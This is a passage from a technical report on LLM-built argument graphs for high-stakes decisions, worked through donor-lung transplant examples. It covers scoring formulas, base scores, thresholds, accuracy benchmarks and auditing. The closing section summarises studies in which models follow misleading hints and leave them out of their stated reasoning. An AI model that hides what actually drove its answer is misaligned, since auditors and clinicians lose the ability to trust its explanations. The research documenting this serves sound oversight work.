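| Combined attack | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Support minus attack | 0.02 | 0.5 |
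| Share of the remaining distance to 1 | 0.02 | 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2 |
| Final strength | 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.02) = 0.51 | 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.60 |

If the system accepts any proposal that scores above 0.5, both formulas accept this one.

### Counting one objection twice

Suppose the attacking argument is that the donor's smoking will make the graft fail. An LLM then adds the same objection in different words, that years of cigarettes have left the lung too damaged to last, and also gives it a score of 0.9.

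With DF-QuAD, the combined attack rises to 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99, and the proposal's strength falls to 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.07) = 0.465. With quadratic energy, E becomes 1.4 − 1.8 = −0.4, h is about 0.14, and the proposal's strength falls to about 0.43. Both verdicts change from accept to reject, although nobody has offered a new reason.

| Copies of the objection | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
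| 1 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.465 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

Further copies make little difference to DF-QuAD here because its combined attack can't exceed 1, whereas quadratic energy adds another 0.9 for each copy. Repetition affects DF-QuAD more when the argument is weak, since two copies of an objection scored at 0.3 combine to 0.51. DF-QuAD combines arguments using the formula for the probability that at least one of several *independent* events happens, so it suits independent reasons but not paraphrases. Neither method's formula distinguishes the two, because its only inputs are scores and links.

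One solution is to ignore the number of arguments. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) contrasts two older rules for graphs with attacks only. One favours the number of attackers over their quality, and the other does the reverse. If DF-QuAD used only the strongest argument on each side, the lung would score 0.45 however often anyone repeated the objection. But the supporter scored at 0.6 would then be ignored, and so would a biopsy that independently confirmed a scan's finding.

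Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues point out in *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments* that arguments are often not completely independent and may overlap. Amgoud and David's *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity* therefore adds a first step, before the usual two, in which a function adjusts the attackers' strengths according to their similarity. If the function treated the second objection as a complete duplicate and reduced its strength to zero, the lung's scores would return to 0.51 and 0.60.

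Similarity between arguments is hard to measure. Two laboratories that independently find the same infection may report it in almost identical words, while an argument about emphysema and one about poor lung function may sound different but rest on the same scan. It is therefore better to compare the evidence behind arguments than their wording. Past cases need the same care, because ten successful transplants by one exceptional surgeon are weaker evidence about smokers' lungs than ten by different surgeons. Amgoud argues in *Evaluation of Analogical Arguments by Choquet Integral* that a semantics for arguments from similar cases should account for such redundancy, and for arguments that are stronger together than separately.

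In a small graph, a doctor can merge arguments that rest on the same evidence before scores are calculated. Otherwise, the verdict may depend on whether an LLM wrote a reason as one argument or split it into three. Merging matters most in systems like ArgEval that set no limit on the number of arguments.

### What each formula gets wrong

*Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) compares four formulas on a claim about AI and employment. The claim has a base score of 0.5, an attacker at 0.9 and supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. Its final strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under the Euler-based formula. The paper reports 0.62 under the fourth formula, which comes from neural networks, but the printed equation gives 0.35. If 0.35 is used, all four formulas rate the claim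 as weak, with strengths ranging from 0.19 to 0.41.

DF-QuAD has a more serious problem with scores near 1. If one supporter has a strength of 1, no number of attackers can push the claim below its base score. Even in the lung example, where the combined support is 0.92, the proposal can never fall below 0.46. An LLM that is too confident in one supporting argument can therefore prevent objections from pushing a dangerous proposal far below its base score. Alfano and colleagues check the formulas against twelve principles from earlier research, and DF-QuAD breaks five, including *open-mindedness*, which requires that enough evidence can move a score as close to 0 or 1 as anyone likes.

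Quadratic energy satisfies all twelve, but it uses only the difference between the two sides' total strengths. Suppose a claim and all the arguments about it have base scores of 1. Two attackers and no supporters reduce the claim to 0.2, and so do 102 attackers and 100 supporters. Alfano and colleagues consider this counterintuitive because the second debate is almost balanced, and they propose formulas that also use the total. Whether that is an improvement depends on the arguments. In a dispute about employment, a near tie should probably leave the claim near its base score. But if the two extra attackers are independent, fatal medical objections, a hundred reassuring arguments shouldn't weaken their effect.

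Mutual attacks cause trouble for both formulas, because each argument's strength depends on the other's. Suppose B and C in the smoker's lung example both have base scores of 1. If a program updates them together with DF-QuAD, each drops to 0, then returns to 1, and so on forever. Potyka (2019), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation*, shows that guaranteeing a stable answer usually limits how far scores can move from their starting values, and that updating the scores continuously can prevent the switching without that limit. With continuous updates, B and C would both settle at 0.5, and a proposal with a base score of 0.5 would fall to 0.25. The system would then appear to reject the transplant, although the conflict between B and C is unresolved. Wang and Shen, in *Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation*, say that existing methods cover only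 graphs with no cycles or with special kinds of cycle, and propose a more general method.

### Where the base scores come from

The formulas can't correct bad base scores. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) explains that a QBAF sets the permitted range of a base score but not its value, so somebody has to supply the value.

| Source of the score | Advantage | Main weakness |
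|---|---|---|
| Experts | They know which considerations matter | They may struggle to express a judgement as a number |
| One fixed value, such as 0.5 | It is simple and favours no argument | A trivial point counts as much as a grave one |
| A prompt to an LLM | It can score any argument immediately | The score can change with the wording |
| A trained scoring model | Its scores are adjusted to give correct verdicts | It needs many cases with known answers |

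*From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) makes the task easier for experts or users by having them rank the arguments, and a program then turns the ranking into scores. The paper's example is a robot that feeds a patient who can't eat independently. Eating slowly is boring and leaves less time with a visiting niece, but eating fast carries a small risk of difficulty in swallowing. When every argument starts at 0.5, quadratic energy gives 0.505 for fast and 0.5 for slow, so the robot feeds the patient fast. When the user ranks safety first, relaxation second and enjoyment last, slow gets 0.54 and fast gets 0.45, so the robot feeds the patient slowly.

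Turning a ranking into numbers still takes judgement. Three equally spaced ranks might become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the user *much* prefers the first to the second, and the designers make that gap three times as large as an ordinary one, the ranks become 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. If the designers choose a range of 0.85 to 0.9 instead, the ranking makes almost no difference.

The swallowing argument also shows that one score can mix how likely a risk is with how much it matters. It scores highly because safety matters to the user, even though the risk is low. Prompts to LLMs often combine an argument's truth with how well it supports or refutes the claim. One version of Qnt-Arg, Han and colleagues' system for judging debates, scores these separately. The base score measures whether the argument is valid, and a weight on the link measures whether it really supports or attacks its target. A surgeon could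 then accept as certain that a donor smoked and dispute only how much that counts against the lung.

Akhtar and Freeman built their system to label data from heating and cooling equipment. In the software they describe, the same program writes an argument and scores it. They suggest using a written scoring guide instead. An assessor would first check whether the cited source applies to the item, and would exclude the argument if it didn't. For a donated lung, this check would exclude an argument about a donor without COPD if it cited a study of donors with COPD. The assessor would then score how direct and specific the evidence is and record the reasons. Akhtar and Freeman haven't tested the guide, and say that independent assessors would need to check whether its scores are repeatable.

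The root argument needs a base score too. Like ArgLLM, Dejl and colleagues' ArgEval can fix it at 0.5 or get it from an LLM, while Qnt-Arg can take it from a model that has already judged the whole question. In the lung example with the duplicated objection, raising the root's base score from 0.5 to 0.8 changes DF-QuAD's result from 0.465 to 0.744. The system would then accept the lung mainly because of a model's unexplained initial score. Setting the root to a neutral 0.5 makes the verdict depend on reasons people can see.

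### Training the scores through the formula

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl et al., 2026) trains a model to produce the base scores. Its method, *inference-time argumentation* (ITA), judges claims as true, false or uncertain. An LLM writes any number of arguments for and against a claim, the scoring model gives each one a base score, and DF-QuAD calculates the claim's final strength, starting from a neutral 0.5.

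The scoring model learns in two stages. It first learns to imitate the scores that a prompted LLM gives. It then learns from claims labelled true (1), uncertain (0.5) or false (0). The program measures the squared difference between the label and the claim's final strength, then works backwards through DF-QuAD to find how each base score contributed to the error. It adjusts the scoring model to reduce that error, so people don't have to supply correct scores for individual arguments.

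In the lung example, suppose the correct answer was to accept the lung, so the target is 1 and DF-QuAD's 0.51 is too low. Raising the stronger supporter's score by 0.01 would add 0.002 to the result, and raising the weaker one's by the same amount would add 0.001. Lowering the attacker's score by 0.01 would add 0.005, so the strongest training signal is to lower the attacker's score. But a lung can work even though someone had a sound objection to it. Training on verdicts can therefore teach the model to give a good argument a low score because the correct verdict went against it.

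Freedman and colleagues tested for two kinds of bad scoring. In the first test, GPT-5 wrote three paraphrases of each of 150 arguments, and they measured how much the scores varied. In the second, GPT-5 wrote 149 sets of arguments in descending order of quality, and they measured how well the scores matched that order, with 1 being a perfect match. They also trained some scoring models on extra examples of both kinds, to make paraphrases score alike and better arguments score higher.

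| Scoring method | Variance between paraphrases | Match with expected order |
|---|---|---|
| LLM prompt | 0.013 | 0.878 |
| Trained on verdicts, using Qwen's arguments | 0.007 | 0.525 |
| The same, with the extra examples | 0.005 | 0.944 |
| Trained on verdicts, using GPT-5's arguments | 0.008 | 0.709 |
| The same, with the extra examples | 0.006 | 0.921 |

Training on verdicts alone made the scores more consistent but much worse at ranking arguments by quality, possibly because it penalises good arguments on the losing side. The extra examples corrected this. However, no doctor or other expert ranked the arguments. The expected order came from GPT-5, and Freedman and colleagues kept a set of arguments only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced that order twice. Most trained versions gave more accurate verdicts than prompted scores did.

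Paraphrases still didn't get equal scores. A variance of 0.005 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07, and in the lung example, raising the attacker's score from 0.90 to 0.93 is enough to take DF-QuAD's result below 0.5. Consistent scores also don't prevent double counting, because the formula counts both paraphrases if both stay in the graph.

Freedman and colleagues also retrained four versions of the scoring model with quadratic energy. Quadratic energy was more accurate than DF-QuAD in three of the four versions on one set of claims, but in only one of the four on the other. Accuracy on these claims gives no clear reason to prefer either formula, so a designer has to consider how each behaves with repeated or extreme arguments.

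### Thresholds and the uncertain band

Someone must set a threshold to turn a final strength into a verdict. ArgLLM accepts a claim only if it scores above 0.5, while Qnt-Arg also accepts a score of exactly 0.5. Qnt-Arg's rule would therefore accept a transplant with no arguments for or against it if the root started at a neutral 0.5.

ITA treats a claim as false if its result is 1/3 or below, true if it is 2/3 or above, and uncertain in between. All four results for the lung, from 0.43 to 0.60, would be uncertain, so the duplicated objection would no longer reverse the verdict. The uncertain band protects against small errors near the middle, but repeating an objection can still change the verdict. A third copy would reduce the quadratic energy result to 0.19 and make the claim false.

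The same band also requires different margins between support and attack under different formulas. With a neutral root, DF-QuAD gives a definite verdict when combined support and attack differ by at least 1/3, while quadratic energy does so when their sums differ by at least 0.71. Freedman and colleagues also tried a narrower band, from 0.4 to 0.6. For one version of ITA, this reduced accuracy from 58% to 54% on one set of claims and raised it from 47% to 49% on the other. Designers therefore can't assume that thresholds chosen on one kind of case will suit another.

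A score of 0.5 can mean that nobody has offered any evidence or that strong evidence on each side cancels out. A surgeon would order a test in the first case and weigh the conflicting evidence in the second. In one of their two test sets, Freedman and colleagues left out the claims labelled as having too little evidence, so ITA's experiments covered only part of this problem. A system should show the combined support and attack next to the final strength, so that the surgeon can tell which case applies.

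Akhtar and Freeman treat the threshold for sending a case to a full debate as a decision with a named owner, and they store the threshold with every record it affects. The same practice would suit the threshold for accepting an organ, since raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 can change who gets a transplant even if nobody edits an argument.

### Why a final strength is not a probability

A strength of 0.60 doesn't mean that the lung has a 60% chance of working. DF-QuAD gives the same lung 0.51, and the two numbers can't both be its chance of success. Akhtar and Freeman describe their own strengths as "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities". If 0.60 were a calibrated probability, about 60% of the lungs with that score would work, and establishing this would require a record of outcomes.

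An argument's strength under their formula can be far from the probability that the argument is right. An argument with no attackers or supporters gets a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, even if its base score is 0. Reading that strength as a probability would give a worthless argument an even chance of being right.

Researchers who want probabilities can use *probabilistic argumentation*, which Alfano and colleagues contrast with QBAFs. It considers every combination of arguments that might hold, applies a rule such as grounded semantics to each, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which the claim is accepted. Suppose objection B has a 90% chance of holding and reply C an 80% chance, independently of each other, and C attacks B but not the reverse. The proposal fails only if B holds and C doesn't:

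0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

The proposal therefore has an 82% chance of acceptance. If the same numbers are treated as base scores and the proposal starts at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives it 0.41 and quadratic energy gives it 0.38. A doctor who confused the two kinds of number could reject a proposal that had an 82% chance of surviving the objection. The 82% reflects only the arguments in the graph, so it isn't the chance that the lung will work. Computing the probability is also slow for large graphs because there are so many combinations.

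### When to be cautious and when to use scores

Some objections should stop an action whatever the benefits. Suppose the attacking argument in the lung example is that the donor had lung cancer, and that it scores 1 because it is certain. With the same two supporting arguments, DF-QuAD gives the proposal 0.46 and quadratic energy gives it 0.57. At a threshold of 0.5, a system using quadratic energy would recommend transplanting a cancerous lung because the two supporting arguments outweigh an objection that should be decisive. Under grounded semantics, an unanswered objection defeats the proposal however many arguments support it.

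Grounded semantics is therefore a better choice when one unanswered danger should be enough to stop the action, and when someone checks each objection before it enters the graph. Without that check, a trivial objection can defeat a proposal if nobody answers it. In the lung example, an objection scored at 0.1 would leave the proposal at 0.91 under DF-QuAD, but grounded semantics would reject the proposal. Being cautious about accepting arguments isn't always safe for patients, because some will die on the waiting list if weak objections or unresolved conflicts keep usable organs from them.

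Graded strengths suit choices between several acceptable options when no single consideration is decisive. For example, an oncologist comparing two courses of radiotherapy has to weigh benefit, side effects and the patient's condition. Grounded semantics might leave both options undecided, but graded strengths put them in order. If the order changes when someone merges two similar arguments or switches the formula used to calculate strengths, the oncologist should treat the options as tied.

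Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues argue that no decision-support method is best everywhere, and that experts in the field should compare the methods' assumptions as well as their outputs. A transplant service could first use grounded semantics to exclude any organ with an unanswered, potentially fatal objection, then use scores to compare the remaining organs. Doctors would have to agree beforehand which objections belong in the first stage, because the scoring formula could let ordinary benefits outweigh any fatal objection they left out.

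## Testing whether the argument layer helps accuracy

An argument graph may be easy to inspect and still lead to less accurate verdicts than the model that generated it would reach alone. Researchers test for this by running the same model with and without the graph and comparing the verdicts.

### What a fair comparison needs

The versions with and without the argument layer should use the same underlying model, input documents and training data. For a donor lung, the plain version would output "accept" or "reject" directly from the donor's record. The argument version would generate and score arguments from the same record, and a formula would compute the verdict. If the argument version also has a second model or an extra guideline, any improvement may have come from that addition.

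The two versions should also use about the same amount of computation, because an LLM often does better when it makes several attempts. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) showed this for debates between LLMs that used no argument graph or semantics. It tested 23 small and mid-sized models. Three copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own, for three rounds in all, and then voted. Where a task left room for improvement, debate was 3 to 7 percentage points more accurate than a single answer. But a vote among nine independent answers did equally well on three of the four automatically marked tasks and better on the fourth. The debates used 3.4 times as many tokens (the fragments of words that LLMs read and write).

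In a more extreme example from *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one model got 66.7% of a set of hard exam questions right when a prompt told it to try several approaches and check its work, and 60.7% when copies of it debated. The single answer used 619 tokens and the debate used 17,401, about 28 times as many. The prompts differed in wording, so the accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable. An argument graph should therefore have to beat both a single direct answer and a vote among several.

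### ArgLLM's early results

Freedman and colleagues first tested ArgLLM in 2024 on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The claims concerned common misconceptions, questions that take several steps of reasoning, and medical exam problems. The best of four ArgLLM versions beat the best of three ordinary prompts in six of the 22 combinations of model and claim set. On the medical claims, it did so with one of eight models. The researchers concluded that ArgLLM was about as accurate as ordinary prompting and easier to explain.

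The strongest model they tried was GPT-4o, which is now old, and they ran it only on the medical claims.

| Method with GPT-4o | Accuracy on medical claims |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 85% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then an answer | 85% |
| Direct confidence score, counted as "true" above 50 | 82% |
| ArgLLM, root scored by GPT-4o | 83% with three arguments, 80% with seven |
| ArgLLM, root fixed at 0.5 | 74% with three arguments, 76% with seven |

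The last two rows differ only in the base score of the root, the argument that states the claim. When GPT-4o scores the root, it is estimating whether the claim is true, and the other arguments only adjust that estimate. Accuracy in this case was within two points of that of the confidence score GPT-4o gave without any arguments. When the root started at a neutral 0.5, so that the verdict depended on the other arguments alone, accuracy was about ten points below that of a direct answer.

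*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) reports the same gap with GPT-4o mini. Letting the model score the root raised accuracy on the medical claims from 64% to 72%, and by seven to ten points on the other two sets. The gap was smaller with Llama 3.1, and with Gemma 2 the neutral root did slightly better on the medical claims. Each test was run only once. The paper also tests replacing the prompted scores of the other arguments with measures that compare ten samples of the model's output. Prompting was not significantly worse than the best alternative in any of the 36 configurations.

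### Predicting who wins a debate

Han and colleagues ran a larger comparison in November 2026 on 2,186 questions from six collections of debates. They removed any text that gave away a debate's outcome, then had the systems read the debate and judge a statement about that outcome, such as whether a reply had changed someone's mind online, which side had gained more audience support, or how the US Supreme Court had ruled.

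DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent LLM, wrote and scored the arguments. Some versions also used a *decision model*, Perplexity Decider, which returns a score for each permitted answer instead of writing text. In Qnt-Arg, the LLM writes arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate. The table shows Qnt-Arg being built up one change at a time.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, neutral root | 65% |
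| Qnt-Arg, neutral root and one score per argument | 72.37% |
| Qnt-Arg, neutral root, with separate scores for arguments and links | 74.75% |
| The same, with the root scored by the LLM | 75.30% |
| The same, with the root scored by the decision model | 78.41% |
| LLM answering directly | 74.38% |
| Majority vote among five LLM answers | 76.44% |
| Decision model answering directly | 76.99% |

Qnt-Arg's best result is four points above the LLM's direct answers, but most of that lead comes from the decision model, which alone was 2.6 points better than the LLM. Adding the graph improved the decision model by another 1.4 points and the LLM by 0.9. A vote over five LLM answers beat the LLM-only version of Qnt-Arg, even though Qnt-Arg has to write and score many arguments (it writes twelve when there are four speakers).

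The root's score is an opaque *prior*, an estimate of the answer made before any argument is considered. Nobody can see how the decision model arrived at it. Without it, Qnt-Arg's accuracy fell to 74.75%, which is below that of the decision model's own answers and only just above the LLM's. This is still a reasonable result for someone who wants the verdict to depend on visible reasons, since it is no less accurate than asking the LLM. But the 78.41% isn't the accuracy of transparent reasoning alone, because it depends partly on the opaque prior.

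One debate shows how the prior and the arguments combine. The motion was to accept performance-enhancing drugs in sport, and the side in favour gained more support. The decision model gave that outcome a score of 0.385, so its direct answer was wrong. The arguments raised the score to 0.526, just enough to correct the answer. Without two rebuttals that cast doubt on whether emotional anecdotes had won over undecided listeners, the score would have been 0.492 and the answer would still have been wrong.

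Arguments helped most when the decision model was unsure. When the model's confidence was at least 0.8, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33. It gained 31 correct answers overall, so it must have gained 39 on the less certain questions. A designer could therefore use the graph only for doubtful cases, which would also save computing. But a surgeon might most want to see objections when a model is confident and wrong, and in this test the graph made confident answers less accurate overall.

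Han and colleagues gave an LLM the same arguments, links, scores and prior as the formula and asked it for a verdict. The LLM was right 75.07% of the time, 3.3 points less than the formula. Making the graph deeper tripled the number of arguments but raised accuracy only from 78.32% to 78.41%, or two more correct answers.

All of this concerns who won the debate, and a speaker can win while being wrong. A program that predicts which surgeon will persuade a transplant committee may not help much in judging whether the lung is safe to transplant.

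### Checking facts against documents

Han and colleagues also tested the systems on three collections of factual questions and claims. Most of the systems read retrieved documents for these tests. The table gives accuracy with ten documents per question.

| System | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM without documents | 78.6% | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| LLM with documents | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
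| Decision model with documents | 76.3% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| ArgRAG | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| Qlt-Arg on every question | 80.3% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| Qlt-Arg only when it rejects a document | 78.4% | 80.5% | 84.0% |

ArgRAG, which computes its verdict from the graph, was less accurate than the same LLM answering without any documents. It was also less accurate than the LLM when each system used only five documents. Adding model-estimated scores to ArgRAG improved its accuracy slightly, but it remained less accurate than the LLM that used the documents directly.

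Qlt-Arg did better, but its verdict comes from an LLM, which can ignore the list of documents that grounded semantics accepts. The list also often added no information, because grounded semantics accepted every document for 73% of the CONFACT questions, 82% of the AVeriTeC claims and 94% of the DeepFact-Bench claims.

Han and colleagues therefore tried a filter that uses Qlt-Arg only when the semantics rejects something and otherwise lets the LLM answer from the documents. With the filter, Qlt-Arg beat the LLM with documents in all six tests, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. Qlt-Arg also gets its credibility scores from a decision model, so a fairer comparison is with that model reading the same documents. Qlt-Arg beat it in four of the six tests. The idea for the filter came from results on these same collections, so it needs testing on new ones.

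Qlt-Arg gives the LLM credibility scores and a list of accepted documents, and a further test on CONFACT measured the effect of each. Accuracy was 78.2% with neither, 78.5% with only the scores, 76.7% with only the list, and 80.3% with both. The list seems to help only when the LLM also has the scores, which show why one document was accepted over another.

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further in letting an LLM overrule the graph. Several LLMs propose answers and argue about them, and a formula scores each answer. The LLM that coordinates the discussion and sets the base scores then acts as a judge, reading a condensed transcript without the graph or its scores. If the judge favours a different answer with enough confidence, the program looks for a single attack or support whose removal would change the graph's answer to the judge's, and may delete it. Jin and colleagues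 report competitive accuracy and, in cases of disagreement, more answers corrected than spoiled. These results measure the graph and the judge together, so a buyer would also need to see the graph's accuracy before any deletion.

### Training the scores on known answers

Prompted scores may be poor, in which case training should help. Freedman and colleagues built ITA on this idea, training a scoring model on claims with known answers. Their comparison is one of the fairest because nearly every system used the same small LLM, Qwen3-8B, and they also trained the competing systems that answer directly.

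Freedman and colleagues used two test sets. The first had 750 claims, divided equally between true, false and uncertain. The second had 1,746 real-world claims from AVeriTeC. Because 68% of these were false, they averaged the accuracy on the three kinds of claim, so that a program that always answers "false" gets only 33%.

| Method | 750 mixed claims | AVeriTeC claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
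| Direct answer, trained on correct labels | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Direct answer, trained by reward | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Arguments, all scored 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
| Arguments, scores from a prompt | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments, trained scores (best on separate validation claims) | 67.7% | 46.0% |

Without training, the argument versions were five to eight points worse than an untrained direct answer on the mixed claims, and about five points worse on AVeriTeC. Training closed the gap on the mixed claims, where the argument versions reached 67.7% against 65.9% for the best direct method, a lead of 14 claims out of 750. The 95% confidence intervals, 64.3% to 71.2% and 62.4% to 69.2%, overlap so much that the lead may be due to chance. On AVeriTeC, the best argument version reached 47.1%, still behind the best direct method.

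The winning scorer also learned from arguments written by GPT-5, a much stronger model, which the direct methods did not have. Scorers that learned from Qwen's own arguments reached only 59% on the mixed claims. The uncertain claims in the mixed set also came from a different source than the true and false ones, so any of the systems could have gained accuracy by recognising the style of a claim.

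Freedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second small model, Gemma 4. Training again improved the scores, but the best argument versions still scored below untrained direct answers (51.7% against 52.4%, and 40.4% against 44.4%). ITA therefore shows that training makes an argument layer more competitive, but not that the layer improves accuracy.

Training the scorer took only 10 to 20 minutes on three high-end processors, after a few minutes of preparation. Training the LLM to write better arguments took 11 to 19 hours on the same equipment. The argument training raised accuracy by 0.6 points on the mixed claims and 2 points on AVeriTeC when used with prompted scores, but slightly lowered accuracy on both when used with the best trained scorer.

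### Recommending treatment for a brain tumour

ArgEval's test on glioblastoma is the closest of these experiments to a real safety decision. Dejl and colleagues worked with an oncologist to choose four facts that affect treatment: age, general condition, the tumour's location and a chemical marker in the tumour. They also included the patient's sex, which should not affect treatment. Combining the chosen values in every possible way gave 360 imaginary patients, and an LLM wrote a short description of each.

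The systems scored nine treatments per patient from 0 to 1. Rules, which the oncologist had helped write and had reviewed, labelled each treatment "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended", giving 3,240 labels. The table shows how many labels the systems matched before anyone corrected ArgEval's graphs, and how much text the LLMs processed for all 360 patients. The ranges cover different versions of each system.

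| System | Labels matched with gpt-oss-20b | Labels matched with Qwen3-30B | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct LLM | 87.8% | 86.3% | 17–18 million | 5.4–6.6 million |
| ArgLLM, adapted to this task | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% | 78–96 million | 20–26 million |
| ArgEval | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% | 0.9–4.5 million | 0.6–2.3 million |

ArgEval's best version matched 88.2% of the labels, the highest figure in the study, and its worst matched 44.3%. Only two of the 16 versions matched more labels than the same LLM did when asked directly, and nine matched less than 75%. Dejl and colleagues identified the best version by its results on these same 360 patients, so it might not be the best on new patients. A hospital that picked a version without testing it would probably have got more accurate answers by asking the LLM directly.

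Scoring the root made ArgEval worse in all eight comparisons, although it helped Qnt-Arg and, on factual claims, ArgLLM. ArgEval scores a treatment without using any information about the patient, so a treatment that is good in general starts with a high score even for someone it would harm. This can't be the whole explanation, because the adapted ArgLLM was given the patient's description and scoring the root still made it about two points worse. Designers need to test whether scoring the root helps on each new task.

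The matching rule was generous. A "recommended" treatment counted as matched if it scored between 0.5 and 1, a "maybe" between 0.25 and 0.75, and a "not recommended" between 0 and 0.5. If these ranges include their endpoints, a system that scored every treatment 0.5 would match every label. ArgEval gives that score when the root is neutral and no argument applies to the patient, so some of its matches may reflect a lack of arguments. Even with this rule, the best version was wrong about one treatment per patient on average.

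Dejl and colleagues also measured how well each system ranked the treatments, with 1 as a perfect ranking. All eight versions of the adapted ArgLLM scored between 0.963 and 0.982, while direct answers from the same LLM scored 0.953 and 0.958. ArgEval's best version scored 0.977. This is some of the better evidence that arguments can improve a decision, but ArgLLM wrote at least three times as much text, and the study didn't compare it with a vote among repeated direct answers.

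ArgEval has a clearer advantage in the amount of text generated. Even the version that wrote the most produced less than half as much as the direct LLM that wrote the least. Because ArgEval reuses its graphs, the saving grows with the number of patients and would shrink or disappear for a clinic that saw only a few. The figures leave out the first step, in which an LLM listed the treatments, and the time an oncologist would need to review the graphs.

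### What a buyer or regulator should ask to see

Most of these experiments used models far weaker than the best now available. Stronger models may write better arguments, but they also give better direct answers, so these results don't show which version would gain more. Few of the tasks involved safety, and the medical ones used exam questions and imaginary patients. Real patients often have other illnesses, missing test results and contradictory notes. The accuracy figures also give the same weight to recommending a dangerous operation as to overlooking an optional drug.

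Someone deciding whether to buy or approve such a system should ask for evidence on these points:

1. How accurate is it on real cases of the kind it will handle, compared with direct answers from the same model reading the same documents? The comparison should include a vote among repeated answers at equal cost, and the clinicians' current practice.
2. What produces the final verdict? If an LLM can overrule the graph, the supplier should report how often it does so and how often it is right.
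3. How accurate is the system with a neutral root? The supplier should also count the answers that the arguments corrected and the ones they spoiled, as Han and colleagues did.
4. How many versions did the developers try, and did they choose one before seeing the test cases? They should report the results of all of them, with repeated runs and confidence intervals.
5. Which mistakes does it make? For donor organs, the supplier should report unsafe acceptances, needless refusals and undecided cases separately. A small test can't rule out rare disasters: after 300 independent cases without a dangerous recommendation, the true rate could still be about 1%.
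6. What do the set-up, the expert review and each decision cost, and does the answer arrive while the organ is still usable?

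## Auditing how a decision was reached

Accuracy tests measure how often a system is right, but an auditor investigating a single refused lung or failed graft needs to know how the system reached that decision. If the decision came from an argument graph, the auditor can easily repeat the calculation. Tracing where the arguments and scores came from is harder.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

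When Freedman and colleagues introduced ArgLLM, they argued that its graph explains a verdict as faithfully as a decision tree's rules explain its output. In their later work on ITA, they state more exactly, and correctly, that the verdict is faithful by construction to the arguments and scores that determine it.

However, the guarantee covers only what happens after the LLM has written and scored the arguments. The lung proposal had a base score of 0.5, supporters at 0.8 and 0.6, and an objection about smoking at 0.9. DF-QuAD gave it 0.51, just enough for acceptance. If the donor's file also contained a note that two other hospitals had refused the lung, the LLM might write the same three arguments but score the smoking objection at 0.95 because of the note. The result would fall to 0.485, and the system would refuse the lung. The graph would correctly show that the smoking objection outweighed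 the support, but not that the note had raised the objection's score.

| Question about the decision | Can the graph answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which arguments and scores produced the verdict? | Yes |
| What would the verdict be with a different score, or without one argument? | Yes, after recalculation |
| Why did the LLM write these arguments and not others? | No |
| Why did it score this one at 0.95? | No |
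| Are the arguments true? | No |

Jin and colleagues warn that when base scores are extreme, attacks and supports can have almost no effect on the final strengths. The graph would still be faithful in the narrow sense, but the base scores assigned by the LLM would in effect have determined the decision.

### Reasons that did not drive the answer

The invented note about other hospitals resembles a standard experiment, in which researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model follows it and mentions it in its explanation. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 100 medical exam questions and three models that newer ones have since replaced. When the hint named a wrong answer, GPT-5 chose that answer 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these tests,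 while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but they don't always mention what influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues tested two such models in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from 40% to 90%. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

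A model's working can also mention influences that its final answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 answers that had followed a misleading hint. In 55% of them, the working mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't. Both mentioned it in 32%, and neither did in 12%. Young detected mentions by searching for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked", which can miss a paraphrase or pick up an unrelated use of the word. Even so, an auditor who has only the finished arguments will probably miss influences that the working would have revealed.

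Another kind of experiment deletes a stated reason and checks whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues found that removing one step of the explanation changed the answer only about 10% of the time. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 medical questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. Deleting one of these concepts from the question changed the answer only 23% of the time.

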